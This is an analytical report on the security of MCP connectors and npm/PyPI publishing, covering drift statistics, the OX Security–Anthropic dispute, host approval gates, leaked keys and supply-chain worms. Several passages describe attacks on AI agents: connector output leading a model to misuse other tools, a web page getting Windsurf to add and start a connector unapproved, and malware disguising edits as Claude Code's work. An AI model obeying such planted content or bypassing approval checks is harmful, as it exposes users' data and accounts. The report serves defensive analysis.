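Such a prompt would not catch a connector that turns malicious without moving. None of the 72,606 records includes a list of tools, so a remote connector can change what its tools do without any trace in the index. Similarly, the one-line backdoor in the postmark-mcp package would have appeared in the index as a new version number, which the census doesn't count as drift.

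### Drift and security weaknesses

Connectors with silent drift were more likely to have a high-severity finding, with an odds ratio of 2.96. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. In a hypothetical case where 8% of stable connectors had such a finding, their odds would be 0.08 ÷ 0.92, or about 0.087. Multiplying by 2.96 gives odds of 0.257 for connectors with silent drift, which corresponds to a share of about 20%, somewhat less than triple the 8%.

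Editing a description can't open a network port, so the drift is unlikely to cause the weaknesses. Kraishan suggests that both come from careless development, but the link could also have more ordinary explanations. A connector with a remote address has one more field that can change and is also more likely to contain the network code that the scanner flags. A project with many releases has had more chances to edit its description and more time to accumulate code. The 2.96 figure doesn't adjust for any of these differences. The census also scanned the code only once, so it can't show whether the drift or the weakness came first.

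A directory could still use drift to decide which connectors to inspect first, since checking for drift requires no source code. But drift would be a poor reason to reject a connector, and fixing it would not make the connector safer.

### Whether stars indicate safety

Kraishan concludes that GitHub stars are a poor guide to safety. Across all 14,353 connectors, the rank correlation between stars and the number of findings was 0.008. A value of 1 would mean that connectors with more stars always had more findings, −1 that they always had fewer, and 0 that there was no consistent relationship.

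Yet stars look useful in a second analysis, which compares connectors while holding code size, age and a few other factors constant. Each one-unit rise in the natural logarithm of (1 + stars) multiplies the odds of a high-severity finding by 0.78. A connector with 1,000 stars is 6.91 units above one with none, so its odds are

0.78^6.91 ≈ 0.18

or a little under a fifth of those of an otherwise identical connector.

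Both results can hold because popular connectors tend to have more code, and more code means more findings. Each one-unit increase in the logarithm of (1 + files) multiplies the odds by 1.94. For example, the model gives a connector with 1,000 stars and 39 scanned files about the same odds as one of the same age with no stars and two scanned files. The stars multiply the odds by 0.18, but the extra files multiply them by about 5.6. Popular connectors also tend to be older, and older projects had more findings.

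The first result is more relevant to someone who picks a connector by its stars alone, because a more popular connector also tends to have more code. The second is more useful for choosing between two connectors of similar size and age that do the same job, where having more stars is a modest point in a connector's favor. The most popular tenth of connectors had the lowest share of high-severity findings, 7.5%, compared with 18.6% in the second-least popular tenth, but the share did not fall steadily between them.

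The scanner may also be somewhat biased against popular projects, because both analyses use its uncorrected findings and a larger project gives it more chances to raise a false alarm. However, the findings are mostly accidental flaws, and stars are much weaker evidence against deliberate malware. The operators behind the fake cryptocurrency connectors had their own set of accounts for giving stars. Recent maintenance, another sign that users often rely on, made no reliable difference in the model.

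### Why another study found weaknesses in 86%

Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) report a far higher rate in *MCP-in-SoS*. They found at least one weakness in 191 of 222 connectors written in Python, or 86%. All 222 had more than 100 stars, so the rate should have been low if popularity were the main influence.

| Researchers | Connectors scanned | Share with a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Gao | About 31,000 | 2.7% |
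| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 | 7.2% |
| Kraishan, high severity, corrected | 14,353 | 7.6% |
| Kraishan, any weakness, uncorrected | 14,353 | 15.2% |
| Kumar and colleagues | 222 | 86.0% |

Differences in method probably explain most of the gap. Kumar and colleagues used three analysis programs and counted 51 types of weakness, while Kraishan searched for eight. The popular projects in Kumar's study probably also contained more code than the typical entry in the index, which had one star. Kumar and colleagues recorded 15,962 findings, an average of 84 per flagged connector, compared with about two in Kraishan's census.

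The researchers also report no correction for false alarms. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, drafted many of the search rules, and the researchers refined them until they ran reliably, but a rule can run reliably and still produce false findings. A correction might not lower the 86% by much, because most of the findings in a connector with 84 could be wrong and at least one could still be real. It would lower the total number of findings more.

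The definition of a weakness matters just as much. The most common finding, in 154 connectors, was missing authorization, meaning that the code doesn't check whether a caller is allowed to do what it requests. This is serious for a remote connector with many users, but a local one that exchanges messages only with the host that started it has no other callers to check.

Kumar and colleagues also place 66% of the flagged connectors in their "high" or "very high" risk bands. They set the bands by rescaling the scores so that the lowest in the group became 0 and the highest 100. A connector in the "high" band is therefore riskier, by their formula, than many others in the same study. If every project fixed nine-tenths of its flaws, the same calculation could still put many connectors in that band.

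## What host applications check before a connector runs

Neither the official index nor most directories check whether connectors are safe. That makes the host application the last program that could refuse to start a bad one, yet many hosts run whatever command their configuration contains. In April 2026, OX Security called this a critical design flaw in the protocol, while Anthropic said it was expected behavior. They were largely arguing about different situations, since OX's worst cases are web applications that let a stranger choose the command, and Anthropic's defense applies to someone choosing a program for their own laptop.

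### OX's case

To start a local connector, a host usually passes a command to an official MCP software kit, which has the operating system run it. The kit doesn't check beforehand that the command starts a connector. If it starts a different program, the kit detects this only when the program fails to reply in the right format, and by then the program has run. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that also promotes its author's own alternative, all ten official kits work this way.

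This is harmless as long as only the machine's owner can write the command, but OX Security found many products where other people could. Its *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes LangFlow, a tool for building AI workflows. Anyone who could reach a LangFlow server over the network could run any command on it, without a password, by adding a "connector". Two other products, Letta and DocsGPT, left local connectors out of their web forms, but their servers still accepted them if someone altered the request. OX ran commands on six live platforms and sent developers more than 30 reports.

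The function is probably part of the problem, since so many teams make the same mistake with it. "Developers are not security engineers," OX's researchers say in ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*. They argue that one change to the kits would protect every product built on them. Their best example is Flowise, which had followed the usual advice and accepted only a few commands. OX got around the restriction because one of the permitted commands could run others.

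OX proposed four changes. The kits would start only connectors described in a fixed manifest and would block high-risk programs by default. Developers would have to set a "dangerous mode" flag before using a command their program assembles while running. Directories would require manifests signed by developers whose identity they had verified. Anthropic declined all four, according to flyingpenguin.

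### Anthropic's case

OX contacted Anthropic on January 7, 2026. Anthropic replied that starting a process is an explicit part of how local connectors work and that the design is "a secure default". Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* explains further that a local connector may have the same rights on the computer as the host, so a malicious one "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". It also states that the kit is not a sandbox and leaves isolation to whoever runs the connector.

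Other companies agreed. The security firm ARMO argued that starting a connector is no more dangerous than running `npm install`, according to Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE*. LangChain, which makes a popular toolkit for AI applications, told OX that the application's author has to check input from untrusted sources. Cantina sensibly says the danger begins when a model, a user of the product or a writable file can set the command.

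Anthropic has the better argument on a developer's laptop. A kit that blocked npx and uvx would break the standard instructions for most connectors, but allowing them would let any package on npm or PyPI run. The agent library llmist did add a list of permitted commands, but its documentation, *MCP Security*, acknowledges that an allowed npx can still install a malicious package.

For web applications, OX's case is stronger, and the flag looks like the easiest of its proposals to adopt. An honest developer would have to add only one line, and doing so might make them ask who controls the command. But most hosts read their commands from a configuration file, so most would have to set the flag, and developers would soon copy that line without thinking. The flag would probably have prevented some of the mistakes OX found, but far from all of them.

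### The 150 million downloads and 200,000 instances

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* attributes the 150 million downloads to the official kits. The breakdown that flyingpenguin gives is different:

73 million (official Python kit) + 57 million (LiteLLM) + 22 million (FastMCP) = 152 million

The total matches OX's figure, but LiteLLM and FastMCP are third-party software. LiteLLM mainly passes requests to language models, so many of its users may never start a connector. One installation can also be counted twice, because software built on the official kit downloads the kit too. Neither source gives the period the downloads cover. Repeat downloads by build servers inflate all three numbers.

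The 200,000 figure is an estimate of vulnerable installations. OX found 7,374 with Shodan, a search engine for machines connected to the internet, so the estimate is about 27 times what it observed. The products OX describes are mostly applications that start connectors, though many readers will take "servers" to mean the connectors themselves. LangFlow, for example, accounted for 915 publicly reachable installations. OX claims to have broken into six platforms, so flyingpenguin is wrong to write that it broke into thousands of installations.

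Smimite, in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, considers the report worth reading but says its headline suggests more than the technical finding supports. That seems right. The flaws in individual products were serious, and some let strangers take over a server, but neither large number measures how many people were exposed to them.

### What has changed since

Anthropic changed its guidance after OX's first report and now advises people to use local connectors "with caution", according to MCPProxy (2026). Several projects, including LiteLLM and DocsGPT, released fixes. Upsonic, an agent framework, added a warning instead.

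The protocol had its largest revision on July 28, 2026. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) lists the main improvements as easier scaling over the web, built-in OAuth authorization and interfaces supplied by the connector. None of these restricts which program a local configuration entry can start. Kale argues that the revision shifts more security enforcement onto developers and the companies that run connectors, where Anthropic had said the responsibility lay.

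Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, Tom's Hardware reports. OX may therefore have to persuade others besides Anthropic. The MCP project now has a security group whose remit includes ways for a host to verify a connector's identity before using it. The group lists the isolation of local connectors as a matter for MCP's working group on transports, which are the means by which hosts and connectors exchange messages.

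### What 1,723 applications do

To find out what checks developers have built into host applications, Majeed and colleagues ran 46 searches on GitHub, which returned 21,355 projects. They dropped tiny projects and those with fewer than ten stars, then used the language model GPT-5 to identify host applications among the remaining 6,990 or so. On 68 projects that the researchers had labeled by hand, GPT-5 found 19 of the 21 host applications and did not mislabel any other project as one. The final set contained 1,723 host applications.

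A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, then read up to 20 relevant files for each set of questions about an application. Its answers matched the researchers' answers 98.3% of the time on the 50 applications they had used to design the categories, and 96.5% of the time in a later check of 30 applications. Errors of that size would not change the overall findings.

| What the application does | Share |
|---|---|
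| Logs at least some connector activity | 90.8% |
| Lets users switch connectors or tools on and off | 77.2% |
| Requires a person's approval before a tool runs | 37.2% |
| Has neither switches nor approval | 20.0% |

The most common combination, at 40.0%, was logs and switches without approval. In NextChat, for example, the model's request goes straight to the connector and the application only records it. ChatMCP shows a dialog that the user must answer before the request proceeds. 5ire lets the user allow a tool once or always. Choosing "always" stops further prompts for that tool, so the 37.2% overstates how often users review individual calls.

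The 20.0% with no active gate is the more worrying figure, though some applications in the study need a gate less than others. About a fifth of the 1,723 are tools for building or testing AI systems, where a developer may trigger each call by hand. The study also gives equal weight to a project with ten stars and one with thousands of users, and it excludes closed-source hosts such as Cursor.

### Why scanners miss connectors

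Dependency scanners look for files with known names, but connector lists have no standard filename. Of the 85.2% of applications that keep the list in a file, 30.7% use the most common name, "mcp.json". A scanner that looked only for that name would find a list in about 26% of all applications (0.852 × 0.307). Checking more names would find more lists, but 23.5% of applications keep some or all of the list in a database. A few write it into their source code or take it from the command line, so there is no separate file to find.

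The scanner then has to work out that an entry such as "npx -y example-notes-connector" refers to an npm package, and look up that package and its dependencies. General vulnerability databases already have records for postmark-mcp and mcp-remote, so Majeed and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that there is no vulnerability database for connectors. A scanner could use those records if it knew which connectors a company had installed.

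### Keys in configuration files

Configuration files often contain keys as well as commands. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* lists 24,008 different secrets found in connector configuration files on public GitHub, of which 2,117, or 8.8%, still worked. Google API keys made up 19.2% of the working secrets, and PostgreSQL connection strings another 14%, or about 300. A connection string usually contains the database's address, user name and password, so anyone who finds one may be able to log in without any other information.

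GitGuardian partly blames the connectors' documentation, which often tells users to write the key directly into the file. A developer who later shares the project on GitHub also shares the key. The count covers only public files, and GitGuardian found that private company repositories are about six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets.

A key can also leak from a file on the laptop. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that many keys are stored unencrypted in predictable places. Malware can find them there, a flaw in an unrelated program may let an attacker read the file, and an automatic backup can copy it to the cloud.

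A simple improvement is to store the key in an environment variable and put only the variable's name in the file. This makes the file safe to share, but the connector still receives the key. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* instead recommends an OAuth token that the host obtains when needed and keeps in a vault (a protected store for secrets).

### Four controls compared

| Control | What it limits | What it leaves open |
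|---|---|---|
| Approval before a tool runs | Which of the model's requests reach the connector | What the connector does with them, and what it does at start-up |
| List of permitted connectors | Which connectors can start | Later versions, unless the list fixes the version and its dependencies |
| Isolated process | Files, network addresses and other programs | Misuse of whatever the connector needs for its job |
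| Narrow credentials | What the connector can do in an outside account | Misuse within those limits, and files on the computer |

Suppose a malicious calendar connector has a key to the user's whole work account. The user asks about Friday, and the host shows a prompt to approve the model's request to list that day's appointments. The user approves. The connector fetches the appointments, but it also downloads the last year's email and sends it to a stranger.

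The prompt would show nothing wrong, as with the hidden email copy in postmark-mcp, because it shows only the model's request, which was legitimate. Prompts are much more useful for catching a model's mistakes, such as a request to delete the wrong folder, because those are visible in the request.

A list of permitted connectors would stop the theft only if whoever drew up the list had noticed the malicious code. The list would also have to name specific packages, since one that permits "npx" allows every package on npm. Its main advantage is that it applies before the connector starts, so it can block a connector that malware has added to the configuration.

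Isolation would help more here. Archestra's *MCP STDIO Command Injection* recommends a container that has no access to the user's home folder, receives only selected environment variables and blocks outgoing traffic by default. If the container allowed connections only to the calendar service, the connector could not send the email directly to the stranger's server. The connector might still leak the email through that service, for example by inviting the stranger to an event with the stolen text in its description.

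The text a connector returns can also bypass isolation by leading the model to misuse a different tool outside the container, as NHIMG's *How do sandboxed MCP servers still create security risk?* points out. OX adds that attackers can use a sandboxed machine's computing power, for instance to mine cryptocurrency.

A key that could only read the calendar would have kept the email out of reach, whatever the connector's code did. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* also forbids connectors to accept tokens that were not issued for them, so a token stolen from one connector should be useless at another. Of the four, narrow credentials probably give the most protection for the effort when a connector works with an outside account, because the service enforces the limit and the user sets it once. They don't protect files on the user's laptop, so a local connector from an unfamiliar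 publisher also needs isolation.

### Codex, Visual Studio Code and Cursor

Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding assistant, passes the configured command straight to the operating system, which is the behavior OX objected to. *The MCP STDIO Remote Code Execution Flaw* (Vaughan, 2026) describes five protections around this behavior. Codex reads a project's own connector list only if the user has marked the project as trusted, and it also has a sandbox, lists of allowed tools, approval rules and an automatic reviewer. The sandbox helps against a malicious connector only if it encloses the connector's process as well as the commands the model runs. Codex's configuration can also pass a key by the name of its environment variable.

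Visual Studio Code and Cursor both ask for consent when a user installs a local connector with one click. Delimarsky (2025), in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, used them as models for a rule that the MCP project has since adopted. A host that offers one-click installation must show the complete command, warn that it may be dangerous, and wait for the user to agree. This would expose a command that plainly does something other than install a connector, but not a malicious package, because legitimate installations also use "npx -y" followed by a plausible name.

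The rule also covers only one-click installation, but a coding assistant can often edit the connector list itself. OX found that Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot require at least one action from the user before the model can change the list. Windsurf required none, so a malicious web page could get it to add and start a connector without the user's approval. OX's advisory lists every version of Windsurf as affected. Cursor told OX that its own behavior was by design because the user must accept the edit. OX replied that people may accept it without knowing what the new entry does. A host could address that by showing the full command again before a new or changed entry starts, regardless of who wrote it.

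## npm's new rules for publishing and installing

A new rule at npm can affect everyone who publishes or installs packages there, while a fix to one host application protects only that application's users. GitHub, which owns npm, has changed many of npm's rules since mid-2025, largely in response to worms, malware that steals one maintainer's credentials and uses them to infect other packages. Stolen tokens now expire sooner, and the newest version of npm no longer runs install scripts automatically. But attackers have published malware through the build services that GitHub recommends in place of tokens. None of the new rules stops a publisher from adding malicious code on purpose, as the publisher of postmark-mcp apparently did.

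### What is in force, optional or planned

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| New two-factor logins use a passkey or security key | In force since October 2025 |
| New publishing tokens expire after 90 days at most | In force since October 2025 |
| 72-hour freeze after certain account changes | In force since June 2026, for high-impact accounts |
| npm blocks install scripts | Default in npm 12, released in July 2026 |
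| Trusted publishing | Optional since July 2025 |
| A maintainer approves each release | Optional since May 2026 |
| Minimum release age | Optional in npm, three days by default in GitHub's update tool |
| Tokens that skip two-factor login can no longer publish directly | Planned for about January 2027 |

New publishing tokens last seven days unless the maintainer asks for longer, according to Speakeasy's *Securing Your NPM Publishing*. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) also scheduled the end of npm's older, long-lived tokens for that November. A token found in an old backup will therefore probably be useless, but one stolen from a machine in daily use may still work.

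The freeze applies when someone changes the email address of a high-impact account or uses a recovery code. GitHub (2026) says this gives the real owner time to notice and recover the account. The freeze would probably have blocked the axios hijack, because the maintainer's account had a new email address when the attacker published. But an attacker who knows the rule can avoid triggering it by leaving the address unchanged, and most connector maintainers' accounts probably don't count as high-impact.

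### How trusted publishing works

GitHub's build service is called GitHub Actions, and a file in the project's repository, the workflow, lists the steps it should follow. Trusted publishing lets the build service publish a package without a stored token:

1. On npm's website, the maintainer names the repository and workflow file that may publish the package.
2. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token that names the repository and the workflow.
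3. npm checks the signature and compares the token with the maintainer's settings.
4. If they match, npm returns a publishing credential that expires within minutes.
5. The workflow uses that credential to upload the new version.

Trusted publishing leaves no long-lived publishing token for a thief to find. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) said npm would "only accept publishes from the specific workflow you've authorized". But according to npm's current documentation, tokens and manual publishing still work alongside it. The axios attacker got around trusted publishing this way. A maintainer can block tokens with a separate setting, but someone who passes the two-factor check can still publish by hand.

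### What a provenance attestation proves

When a public project publishes this way from GitHub or GitLab, npm automatically adds a provenance attestation, a signed statement of which repository and build process produced the package. Users can then check whether a package came from Postmark's repository, for example, but the attestation doesn't show whether the code is safe. An attestation for postmark-mcp would have correctly identified the publisher's own repository, and the connector would still have copied the emails.

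A missing attestation is weak evidence that a release is malicious, because npm doesn't create attestations for private repositories or for CircleCI, the third build service it supports. It is stronger evidence when earlier releases had one, as with axios. A worm that reached the popular packages keyv and cacheable later in 2026 spread mostly through versions published with stolen tokens and without attestations. Endor Labs' *npm malware compromises keyv and cacheable with 500m weekly downloads* counts 1,136 malicious versions of 384 packages in that attack. A program that refused any release missing its package's usual attestation could have caught many such versions.

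### Mini Shai-Hulud: malware with valid attestations

That check would have failed in May 2026. TanStack, a project that makes JavaScript libraries for websites, used trusted publishing. An attacker got malicious files into a cache that its build jobs shared. When a maintainer later merged a legitimate change, the release job loaded those files, which took the job's identity token from the machine's memory. npm accepted the genuine token, so the attacker didn't need a maintainer's password or second factor.

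The infected versions ran a script during installation that collected passwords and tokens. On a build server with permission to publish, the malware also released infected versions of that server's packages, so the worm spread without further work by the attacker. OpenSourceMalware's *TeamPCP Hits TanStack, OpenSearch, and Mistral with Mini Shai-Hulud* lists 170 npm packages and two on PyPI, a count from early in the attack. TanStack owned 42 of the npm packages, and the automation company UiPath owned 64. Three packages appear to be connectors, judging by their names: cmux-agent-mcp, nextmove-mcp and @squawk/mcp.

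The malicious releases carried valid attestations that named the right repository. But as with the false Oura connector, the malicious code wasn't in the project's source, so reading the source would not have revealed it. The worm also wrote files into victims' repositories for Claude Code and Visual Studio Code to load, and disguised those changes as Claude Code's work.

Three weeks later, attackers exploited a different gap to publish the malicious Red Hat packages. According to BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, they used a compromised account to put a counterfeit release workflow on temporary branches, which are side copies of the project's code. The rules protecting the main branch didn't apply there, and npm accepted the workflow because its required settings cover the repository and the workflow's filename but not the branch.

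A maintainer can close that gap by also naming a GitHub "environment", which can limit publishing to chosen branches. The field is optional, and many maintainers leave it blank. Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* says the setup takes about five minutes per package. Attackers have continued to use the method. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the security company CloudSEK linked another campaign to a compromised package with valid provenance.

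GitHub has since made build jobs harder to hijack. In June it stopped less trusted jobs from changing the cache that release jobs use, the method attackers used against TanStack. From December 2, it also blocks by default a type of job that strangers can trigger by proposing a change to a public project. These changes probably matter more than any change to attestations, because an attestation is only as reliable as the build it describes.

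### Approval before release

Staged publishing, the most direct defense against a hijacked build, became available less than two weeks after the TanStack attack. The build service uploads a new version to a queue, and nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with a two-factor check. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) recommends combining staged publishing with trusted publishing, so that the build service can submit a version but not release it.

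This should work well against a worm, because a maintainer who finds an unexpected version in the queue has an obvious reason to reject it. It works less well if the malicious code gets into a release the maintainer is expecting, because few people will unpack the package and compare it with the source. Since September, maintainers can approve a staged version only after npm has scanned it for malware, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). That helps with malware the scanner can recognize.

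New trusted-publishing settings allow only staged releases unless the maintainer also permits direct ones. Settings created before May 20 still allow direct publishing, so early adopters of trusted publishing don't get the stronger default.

Staged publishing also does not meet the two-person rule, because one maintainer can approve a release alone. An attacker who controls that maintainer's account and second factor can both submit and approve a version.

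### The October 2026 naming flaw

Trusted publishing also had a flaw. GitHub gives every repository a permanent number and includes it in the identity token, but npm checked only the repository's name until the first successful release from that repository. If a maintainer set up trusted publishing but renamed or deleted the repository before ever using it, a stranger could claim the old name, add a workflow with the right filename, and publish new versions of the maintainer's package.

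Bloom Security found more than 1,500 npm packages exposed in this way. Together they were downloaded more than a million times a month, or up to several hundred times for the average package (Zorz, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*). Bloom demonstrated the attack on a package it controlled, and the malicious release would have carried a valid attestation. The attacker's repository had the same name as the old one, so even a user who read the attestation would probably have noticed nothing strange.

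Bloom reported the flaw on June 6, and GitHub confirmed it three days later but didn't announce a fix until October 2, 118 days after the report. The delay is hard to excuse, because GitHub already knew about this kind of problem. In April, GitHub (2026) had announced that identity tokens for cloud services would include permanent repository numbers, because a new owner could otherwise take over a recycled name.

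Under the fix, a new trusted-publishing setting expires unless the maintainer publishes with it within 48 hours. The first release ties the setting to the repository's permanent identity. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) adds that changing the repository requires a new setting, which starts a new 48-hour period. GitHub has not said whether it also tied older settings to the permanent identity if they had already been used to publish a release.

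Nobody knows whether an attacker used the flaw. Bloom says it blocked a customer's AI agent from installing one of the exposed packages, but this isn't evidence of an attack, because an exposed package isn't necessarily malicious. Bloom doesn't say how many of the 1,500 exposed packages were connectors.

### Install scripts in npm 12

Almost every worm and password stealer on npm since late 2025 ran during installation, according to Gooding's *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (2026). npm 12 therefore blocks install scripts unless the user has approved them. It also refuses dependencies that come directly from a code repository or web address instead of the registry, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026).

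Some legitimate packages need their install scripts, for example to compile code for the user's computer. In an ordinary project, the developer reviews the list, approves the necessary scripts and saves the decision in package.json. Connectors started through npx usually have no package.json, and GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) points to a separate setting for them. A user who doesn't know about this setting may notice only that a connector no longer starts.

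The rule would have stopped the axios malware and the script that started Mini Shai-Hulud on each new machine. It gives strong protection on a build server that only installs packages, or on a laptop where a library is installed but not used.

It protects connector users less, because npx starts a connector right after installing it. An attacker can move the malicious code from the install script to the connector's main file, and it will still run. One of the two infected PyPI packages in the May attack, guardrails-ai, used a similar method. It did nothing at installation and downloaded its malware when a program loaded it.

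### What a waiting period does

A user who refuses any package version less than seven days old never installs a malicious version that an attacker publishes on Monday and npm removes on Wednesday. But if Monday's release instead fixes a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, the same user stays exposed until the following Monday.

Applied to real cases, the length of the delay matters:

| Release | No delay | Three-day delay | Seven-day delay |
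|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious axios, removed after about three hours | Exposed | Avoided | Avoided |
| Malicious version removed on day two | Exposed | Avoided | Avoided |
| Malicious postmark-mcp, removed after about eight days | Exposed for eight days | Exposed for five days | Exposed for one day |
| Urgent fix | Available at once | Three days late | Seven days late |

Since July 2026, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates to a project's dependencies, has by default waited three days after a release before proposing it. Security updates are exempt, but only if the flaw is described in a public advisory. Anthropic never published one for the archived SQLite connector. If a maintainer fixes a flaw without an advisory, the fix waits like any other release.

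Waiting seven days to install a new package can help because security companies scan new packages within minutes, so detection doesn't have to depend on the first victims. If everybody waited and nobody looked for malware, the attack would start a week later. Scanning companies are better at spotting obvious malware than one malicious line added to a program that is supposed to send email. An attacker could also write code that does nothing suspicious for the first week, although a scanner that reads the code might still find it.

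Dependabot reads a project's dependency files, so it can help a connector's author but not someone who starts the connector through a line in a host's settings. That user needs npm's own delay option. The need may grow as AI agents install more software on their own. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports Bloom's figure of close to 350 packages installed a month on a developer's machine, not counting dependencies. The figure is based on machines at dozens of organizations and comes from a company with a product to sell, but even a tenth of it would be more than most people would review by hand.

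### How many projects have chosen to wait

Before the three-day default, few projects turned on a delay in Dependabot. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined the 1,462 active projects with a working Dependabot configuration among the 10,000 most-starred on GitHub. Between July 2025 and April 2026, 135 of them (9.2%) turned on a delay. Of the 361 projects that used Dependabot for npm packages, 38 had a delay at the end of that period.

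Seven days was the most common choice, at 64.3% of the general delays. The researchers found a reason for 92 of the 135 decisions, and security was a factor in 83. In 43 cases, the project was responding to a warning from a tool that checks code for security problems. Many maintainers seem willing to adopt a delay once something prompts them, which is a good argument for a default delay.

No project had dropped the delay entirely by the end of April. A few had removed it from some of their dependencies, mostly because Dependabot didn't yet support it there and had stopped working. Adoption rose fastest in March and April 2026, around the time of the axios hijack, though the study can't show that the hijack caused the increase.

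The study measures who used the setting, not whether it prevented infections. Some of the other projects may also have used a different update tool with its own delay. The 9.2% is now out of date as a measure of protection, since Dependabot users get a three-day delay by default. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) notes that many of GitHub's changes similarly alter defaults instead of adding options.

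### What this means for connectors and their maintainers

Nobody seems to have published a count of connectors that use trusted publishing or have attestations, but Krell's sample gives a rough upper limit. Trusted publishing from GitHub requires a package to include a link that exactly matches its repository. In the sample, 25% of packages had no repository link, so at most 75% could have been using trusted publishing from GitHub. The real share is probably much lower, because setting up trusted publishing takes more work than adding a link.

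For a lone maintainer, that work is small but awkward. *How To Publish To NPM From GitHub Actions* (2026) explains that the maintainer must publish the first version of a package by hand, because the settings page doesn't exist until the package does. npm doesn't check the settings when the maintainer saves them, so a misspelled filename causes an error only at the next release. Someone who owns many packages can configure them in bulk with a command that GitHub announced in *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026).

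People who publish rarely can easily miss the 48-hour limit. If a maintainer sets everything up and releases the next version two months later, the setting will have expired. The maintainer then has to delete it, create another and publish within two days. This extra work is minor compared with the benefit of closing the naming flaw, but it falls mostly on the hobbyists whom GitHub most needs to persuade.

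Maintainers who build packages on their own servers cannot use trusted publishing, which works only on machines run by the three supported services. If GitHub keeps to its plan for January 2027, these maintainers' automated tokens will be able to submit a version but not release it, so they will have to approve every release themselves or move to one of those services. A connector with weekly releases would need 52 approvals a year, which might take an hour in total and seems worthwhile for a program that holds other people's passwords.

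### Where PyPI differs

PyPI offered trusted publishing before npm did, and it also limits which build services can take part. A commenter in the forum thread *NPM to implement staged publishing after turbulent shift off classic tokens* quotes PyPI's policy of supporting only platforms with "a reasonable level of usage among PyPI users". The commenter rightly objects that this favors large companies, but some selectiveness is justified because each service PyPI accepts gives attackers another possible way to publish packages.

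npm 12's rule on install scripts doesn't apply to Python packages. Most arrive as ready-built files that run no code during installation, but a package that comes only as source code can run its author's build instructions at that point. In either case, uvx starts the connector straight afterwards. Of the protections discussed here, the one that a uvx user can turn on without the publisher's help is a minimum release age, which Tanaka and colleagues list among uv's options.
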